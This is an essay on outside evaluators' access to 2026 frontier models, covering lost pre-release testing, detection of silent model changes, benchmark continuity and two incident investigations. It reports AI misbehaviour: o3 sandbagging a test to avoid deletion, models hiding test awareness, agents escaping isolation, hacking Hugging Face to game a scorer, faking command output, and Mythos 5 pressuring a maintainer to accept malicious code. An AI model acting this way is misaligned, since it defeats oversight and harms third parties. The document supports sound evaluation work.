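Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, while AISI's pause was still in force. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 beforehand. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

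METR, one of the outside testers, had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The institute, like anyone else, could presumably use Fable 5.1 after its release. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but its safeguards block much of the cybersecurity and biology work that the institute would want to test.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026) counts Opus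 5.5 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* as the second model Anthropic had withheld from the institute within a month.

A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities could find them in American systems, and a government may want to fix those before a foreign body looks for them. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same season, so either American testers had finished with it first or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

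Anthropic gave a limited public explanation. It said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more American and foreign partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

British ministers avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. In private, officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

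Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, had expected something like this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought any British strategy that depended on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the AI Security Institute has more capacity overall than CAISI, the American government's evaluator. If that is right, testing only in the United States means less testing, whatever the effect on American security.

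The Trump administration soon reversed its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times carried the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) and noted that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

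*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict that model, but Anthropic has not confirmed this, so the right starting date is uncertain.

The request was formally for a delay, but postponing a pre-release test until after the release has the same effect as exclusion. The institute could still examine Opus 5.5 in October, when its findings could no longer affect the decision to release the model.

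The institute had no knowledge of Mythos 5.1 to lose, but missing that version left a gap in its record of Anthropic's models. In April it had found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It had access to Mythos 5 in July, but not to Mythos 5.1 afterwards. Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 on time, the institute's own pause would have ruled out its riskiest cyber tests until about 1 October, so Washington is only partly responsible for the missing September results.

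### What the institute received from October to December

The institute's later publications show that it continued to work with both companies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 October, reports experiments that reran the July incident in simulation, so the institute could still use Mythos 5 after the incident. The September restriction apparently applied to new models and did not affect the institute's access to this older one.

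Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are again one model with different safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted form. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card, the technical report released with the model, has a section on testing by the institute. This suggests that the institute had some version of the model before launch. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it does not establish that the institute also ran its full set of cyber tests.

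On 1 December AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved a new test called Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute therefore had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, but the summary does not state when that access began, so it does not confirm that the institute had it before release.

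The institute could also run the new test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, because it still had access. If OpenAI had retired the model, the institute would have had no result from an older model on the same test to compare with the new ones. Retirement attracts less attention than a government order, but it can permanently end an evaluator's access to a model. *Model access for third-parties* notes that companies have not been forthcoming when outsiders ask for retired models.

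The same test has no published result for an Anthropic model. The reason may be ordinary, such as timing. It's also unclear whether the institute has ever received Mythos 5.1. The reports of 11 October concerned unreleased models, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks by then.

### When the information stops

An evaluator can keep its account on a developer's system and still lose much of its evidence. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests supplemented this information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cited METR's findings as consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because both views drew heavily on the same information.

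The terms on which a company shares information also vary between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. After Anthropic's October announcement of closer access for METR, the reviewers expected different terms in future.

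What employees tell evaluators, in interviews like the one about Mythos 5.1 or less formally, is harder to track than documents. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff tell outsiders, but staff who are unsure what the rules allow may be more cautious than the rules require. An evaluator knows when its login stops working, but not when an engineer decides against passing on a warning.

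If employees who used to talk to an evaluator began to hold back, that would interrupt an existing flow of information and so be a loss of continuity in the strict sense.

### What evaluators can say about their access

The IAEA tells its board when it loses a camera in Iran. AI evaluators have no general duty to report lost access, and some agree to limits on what they publish. For example, Anthropic asked METR to redact parts of its October assessment of Anthropic's research, and said this was to withhold information that could help competing developers. METR could still say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

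These terms cover assessments that go ahead. Outsiders learn much less about access that evaluators request but do not get. In the replies to the June post, someone asked whether METR could complain publicly if a company refused it access it needed. The METR researcher guessed that METR would normally say so in its report on the model. Before release, it would complain to the company, and it would go to the government if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. The researcher stressed that this was only a guess and would depend on METR's agreement with the company. In the same discussion, a participant said openly that Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without its filters on AI research.

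Some participants defended keeping quiet about special access because disclosing it could attract hackers, and other groups might ask the developer for the same treatment. One of them wanted outside access to involve as little burden and risk for companies as possible while evaluators were "relying solely on their goodwill". Others replied that a company can easily refuse extra requests, and that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them. The security concern has some force for a model that can find software vulnerabilities. It is a much weaker reason to hide whether an evaluator tested the model through a filter, since readers need to know that to interpret the score.

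When an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, outsiders also cannot tell whether the evaluator had no access, had too little time or chose to work on something else. A short public statement of which models an evaluator received, when, and with which safeguards would make gaps in access visible and reveal very little about the models.

Evaluators are cautious partly because they have little leverage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The institute has not asked for that power. On 12 October, the day after its restored access was reported, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated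 that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Evaluators cannot easily earn reliable access by being better prepared. *Model access for third-parties* reports that, before Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected partners, poor security seemed the main thing likely to keep outsiders from the best models. But the partners were organisations that ran critical computer infrastructure, so a small research group with perfect security would still not have qualified, and by mid-June access depended on citizenship.

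## Comparing a model before and after a gap

An evaluator that regains access to a model can start testing it the same day, but working out what changed during the gap takes longer. The evaluator has to establish whether this is the model it tested before, and then whether the new scores are comparable with the old ones. Often it can identify the model only by its name on a web service, whereas a nuclear inspector returning after a gap can at least read the number on a container.

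### What a model's name does not settle

Outsiders usually reach a closed model through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its output. The developer controls everything behind the API and can put a newer checkpoint under the old name, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), or add a classifier that blocks certain requests. It can also store each of the model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output. Even a change of chips or server software can affect the answers.

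*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives several real examples. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, even though they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many weights. It announced this in a changelog, but a program that still used the old name would have kept receiving answers, now from the other model.

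The changes that matter depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. Only changes to the weights matter for a claim about what a thief could do with stolen weights, but changes to the system prompt and classifiers also matter for a claim about what the public can get out of a product. Fable 5 came back in July 2026 with new safeguards, so it was a different product even if its weights were the same.

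### Testing for a change from outside

A model's answers vary from run to run, so asking the same question before and after a gap proves little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical one, testing whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from one source. One set comes from the API and the other from a reference, which can be a published copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date.

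Their best test counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, a word or piece of a word. It then calculates

difference = average agreement among old answers + average agreement among new answers − 2 × average agreement between old and new

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two old answers match at 20 positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 15. The difference between the sets is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. It would be close to zero if the model had not changed. To check whether a difference of 10 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least that much.

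With about 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent across a range of alterations. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (individual model services) offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced different output from the weights Meta had published.

Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, which are much more informative than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because other traffic on the server affects the calculation, so the method compares averages. In laboratory trials,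 it could detect a single step of further training. On the live services, it found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

The same group's 2026 paper describes the best recent test for a before-and-after comparison, which detects changes with similar sensitivity using only the model's text output. The test uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the token with the highest score. But on a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model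 then gives the same token every time.

To find such prompts, the tester tries very short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then samples each of them 50 times and stores the results. After a gap, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the outputs with the stored results. Using five prompts instead of one makes it much less likely that chance will be mistaken for a change in the model. An unchanged model that is equally likely to produce either of two tokens will give the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1 in 4. If the prompts are independent, the chance that this happens on all five is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

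Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. It gave an altered copy a higher change score than an unaltered one in about 90 percent of comparisons, compared with 61 percent for the next-best text-only method at the same cost. For the smallest alteration, one step of further training, the figure was 87 percent. They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of these, a Mistral redirect, but they had no direct confirmation of the other seven, so the method's false-alarm rate in ordinary use is still uncertain.

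The method also fails completely on some endpoints. A search of 131 endpoints found suitable prompts on only 78 percent of them, and two others did not show the start of the model's reasoning, which the test requires. The researchers left out any service costing more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, so their results provide little evidence about the most expensive frontier models. The tester also needs samples from before the change. Collecting them cost less than half a cent per endpoint, which is a good reason for every evaluator to do it on the first day of access.

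All of this is harder if the provider is trying to hide something. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 analysis of model substitution, points out that a dishonest provider could recognise test queries and send only those to the right model, or mix answers from two models. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses mixing by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. In the main comparison, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and of the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected it. But one substitute, an earlier release of the same model hosted by its developer, was harder to detect.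 When it supplied a tenth of the answers and the requests used the provider's default settings, API-TAIL almost never detected it, even with 400 requests. With fixed settings and short answers, 400 requests were enough 71 percent of the time. API-TAIL also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it to test a closed model.

A positive result may reflect a changed setting rather than a different model. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 percent of substitutions and only 8 percent of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61 percent of cases in which the same model had a different setting for how long to reason before answering. A positive result still gives an evaluator good grounds to ask the developer what changed. A negative result is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found resellers' "GPT-5"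 to be statistically distinct from the official model, but warns that passing such a test does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A fingerprint of the weights from before the gap would be better evidence than any of these tests, though it would not cover the system prompt or the classifiers.

### About 430 runs on each side

Even a confirmed change may not affect the behaviour an evaluator cares about. To find out, the evaluator has to measure that behaviour directly, which takes many runs if the behaviour is rare.

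Suppose that before a gap a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 5 percent of test runs, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 10 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The usual formula for the number of runs on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm limit and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 runs before the gap and another 430 after it. Smaller changes are much more expensive to detect:

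| Rate before | Rate after | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 percent | about 70 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | about 430 |
| 5 percent | 7.5 percent | about 1,470 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | about 2,320 |

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to the limit of its ability and failed every time on another third. Repeating those tasks therefore added almost no information. If an evaluator runs each scenario 10 times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many runs, or about 1,200 on each side of the gap.

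Extra runs after the gap cannot make up for too few saved runs from before it. If the evaluator saved only 100 earlier runs, it would have only about a 44 percent chance of showing that the old rate was different, even if it ran the new model often enough to know the 10 percent rate exactly. If it saved no runs and the old model is out of service, it cannot make the comparison.

A published figure, such as "5 percent of 430 runs", is enough to compare with a later result as long as the definition of the behaviour stays the same. Evaluators often change it because they discover a new way that models cheat or notice that their automatic grader missed cases. They then need the old transcripts to recalculate the earlier figure under the new definition.

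### When the tests change

Evaluators also have to replace their tests as models outgrow them. METR's best-known measurement shows what this does to a series of scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

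Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. METR did not have to run the model again, because it had kept the results of the earlier attempts. It also publishes data that lets outsiders try other methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger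 human testers, because METR had not released the necessary data.

A trend across many models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them, but an evaluator comparing one model before a gap with one after it has to rely on the individual figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Opus 4.6. A later model could have a true horizon several times longer without the difference being clear from the scores. Tenfold increases in time horizon are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

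Unlike new statistics, new tasks require someone to run an old model again before it has a score. Most of the tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 METR introduced version 1.1, a larger set with more long tasks. By the end of February, METR was already describing that set as nearly saturated. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have horizons of 2, 9 and 36 seconds in the original series and no figure in the new one. Anyone can still run GPT-2, because its weights are public, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its API in January 2024. METR may have left these models out because they are too weak to be informative. It has kept the original series available alongside the new one, so the early part of the trend is based on the older tasks.

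Models that evaluators skip can leave a similar gap in the record. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon. It said that its capacity was limited and that each evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of work. If the developers retire those models before they are evaluated, no one outside the companies will be able to fill the gap.

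Changes in tools have the same effect as changes in tasks. For each model, METR chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and returns their results) and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. Suppose an old model scored 30 percent with last year's scaffold and a new model scores 60 percent with this year's. If the old model would score 45 percent with the new scaffold, half of the improvement came from the scaffold. The evaluator can learn this only by running the old model with the new scaffold.

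*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest revision on 20 November. The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which people have to grade, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Graders' standards can drift over a year, but an evaluator that has saved the old outputs can mix them with new ones and have the same people grade both without knowing which is which.

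A comparison can fail even when the model is available. To measure how much AI speeds up developers, METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use it for. When it repeated the study with newer models, some developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR concluded that the method had become unreliable and that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate.

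### Linking scores across different tests

If nobody can run an old model again, a statistical model can still estimate how it would have done. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by giving each AI model a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The factor a reflects how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take. Suppose a retired model scored 50 percent on an old benchmark, and a model still in service scored 80 percent on that benchmark and 40 percent on a newer one. If the factor a is 1 for both benchmarks, the formula implies that the retired model would have scored about 14 percent on the newer one.

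The 14 percent figure is an estimate, and it would be wrong if the developer had quietly updated the connecting model between the two tests. It also relies on a single number to describe a model's ability, so it will be misleading if the retired model was unusually good at whatever the newer benchmark measures.

Important conclusions depend on this kind of link. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the comparison uses progress on the index. Others have converted index scores into time horizons for models that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at an 80 percent success rate such estimates are 33 times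 the horizon OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. The companies' everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which probably explains part of the difference, but a gap that large is still a good reason not to treat a converted score as a measurement.

### Tests the model has seen, and tests it recognises

Even when two models take the same test under the same conditions, their scores may not be comparable, because the later model may have trained on the test. This problem, called contamination, occurs when questions or answers from a test enter a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. The longer a test has been in use, the more chances it has had to leak.

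METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, so it can compare results with and without the public ones. Leaving out the public tasks changed the time horizon of most models by only 5 to 10 percent, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The METR researcher thought the high scores looked legitimate because nearly all of the difference came from a few optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. That seems the more likely explanation, but an evaluator without private tasks would have had no way to check.

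A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test's questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the most important range of task lengths at the time, and that a developer could train on many similar tasks. The model might really improve at such tasks without improving as much at anything else. Switching to a fresh test avoids both problems, but evaluators then need access to the old model to get a score for comparison.

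Contamination tends to make a later model look more capable, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make it look safer. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites these figures as evidence that the problem is getting harder to detect. An evaluator who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed most cases.

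Comparisons can mislead if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it takes the situation to be real and 2 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 percent of tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 percent of runs. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80 percent of tests, the evaluator will see a rate of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent, just over half as high, even though the successor is no safer in real use.

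Capability scores can be affected too. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness affects every test they run with prompts and outputs alone. It cites an experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and in a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Outsiders cannot do this through an ordinary API, which does not let them rewrite the model's reasoning partway through.

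The paper recommends giving outside evaluators raw chains of thought, permission to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's activations, including the ability to change them, which is known as steering. Anthropic had found patterns in the activations of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that were related to recognising a test. When its researchers suppressed these patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants developers that use such methods to give outside evaluators an equivalent. More generally, it wants developers to give outside evaluators the same access as their own testing teams, unless the developers can show that this is unnecessary.

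Developers have some reason to worry about trade secrets. Chauvin and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that researchers have already extracted some trade secrets from token probabilities. Apollo Research replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but it leaves the technical details to future research.

It is also unclear how well the deeper methods work. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in 0.8 percent of cases based on its written reasoning, 6.5 percent based on its activations, and 16 percent using a newer technique for putting activations into words. Nobody knows the true rate, so the evaluator has to decide which method to trust. Suppressing an internal pattern may also affect the model in other ways, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. In early 2026, METR was considering probes of this kind, along with test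 environments realistic enough that a model could not tell them from real use. Such environments require less from the developer, but METR was unsure whether they were feasible.

More access does not always produce a clear answer. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

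These objections are good reasons to be careful with the results, but Apollo Research is still right that tests using only prompts and outputs are losing their value for claims about how a model tends to behave. But a comparison across a gap requires the deeper access both before and after it. An evaluator that had only prompts and outputs in the spring cannot use a steered test in the autumn to show that the model has become worse. The evaluator would also have to steer the spring checkpoint, which is possible only if the developer kept it.

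## What happened while nobody outside was watching

If the developer kept the spring checkpoint, an evaluator can still find out in the autumn what that model could do in the spring. But the checkpoint does not record what the model did over the summer, what the developer used it for, or which staff warnings the developer set aside. Running the model again only produces new behaviour in a new setting.

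The new setting may not bring out the behaviour that mattered. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before expanding its use as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks with network access had been hard to test in 24 hours.

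Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct conduct from records. Two investigations in 2026 tested how well that works.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds helped break into Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR answer seven questions about the incident, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing.

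METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI gave METR two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. METR also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

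For its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR already had some of these transcripts.

METR checked the messages against the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six points, so METR could be fairly sure that no large part was missing by accident. The check is weaker against deliberate omission, because both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. METR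 saw no sign that anyone had removed an agent's messages and transcript together, but this check would not have detected it.

The records were detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one declined to join because it judged the activity malicious.

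### What METR could not settle

The agents had damaged some of the evidence themselves by faking the recorded output of commands in at least 96 transcripts. METR found only small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out more careful fakes. The agents' machines also reset from time to time, erasing recent entries from the transcripts.

The message board had a different weakness, because agents could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the end of the period METR was studying, and by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important, but a copy from 14 July would have left much less doubt.

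The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July. With a log of when jobs started and stopped, and on whose instructions, it might have found out quickly.

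Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught some of the model's mistakes and expected there were others. It also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misreported what it read.

METR also could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable security measure, but it meant METR could only read what the model had done and could not test what it would have done if, say, its task had been possible.

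The agreement imposed the largest limits on METR's investigation. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its plans for preventing another. Mowshowitz wrote in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the model had been loose for more than a week before OpenAI noticed, and that the company had received repeated warnings of such incidents. METR had no mandate to check either claim, so its investigation established very little about what OpenAI had known beforehand, although it established a good deal about what the agents did in one week.

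METR regards this kind of inquiry as only a first stage. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, though METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it worried its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. The transcripts stayed at OpenAI, so METR could not check them again when it later had doubts. It reported that one agent reluctantly decided to sacrifice its own task for the group, but it could not confirm that the agent did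 so.

### The institute's incident

AISI had the opposite position in its own incident. It was the evaluator, and it held the transcripts.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. AISI reported in August that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

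AISI's staff had not been watching either. Their general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. The late discovery did little to hinder reconstruction of what had happened, though, because the transcripts had survived.

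AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and that a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who did AISI's analysis, wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked a maintainer it called a simulated "persona". During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from there while another model simulated the outside world. They ran each model 225 times, 25 at each of nine levels of correction.

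Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even after the researchers had made all 16 corrections. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Yet once they had made about four corrections, if they stopped the task and asked, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

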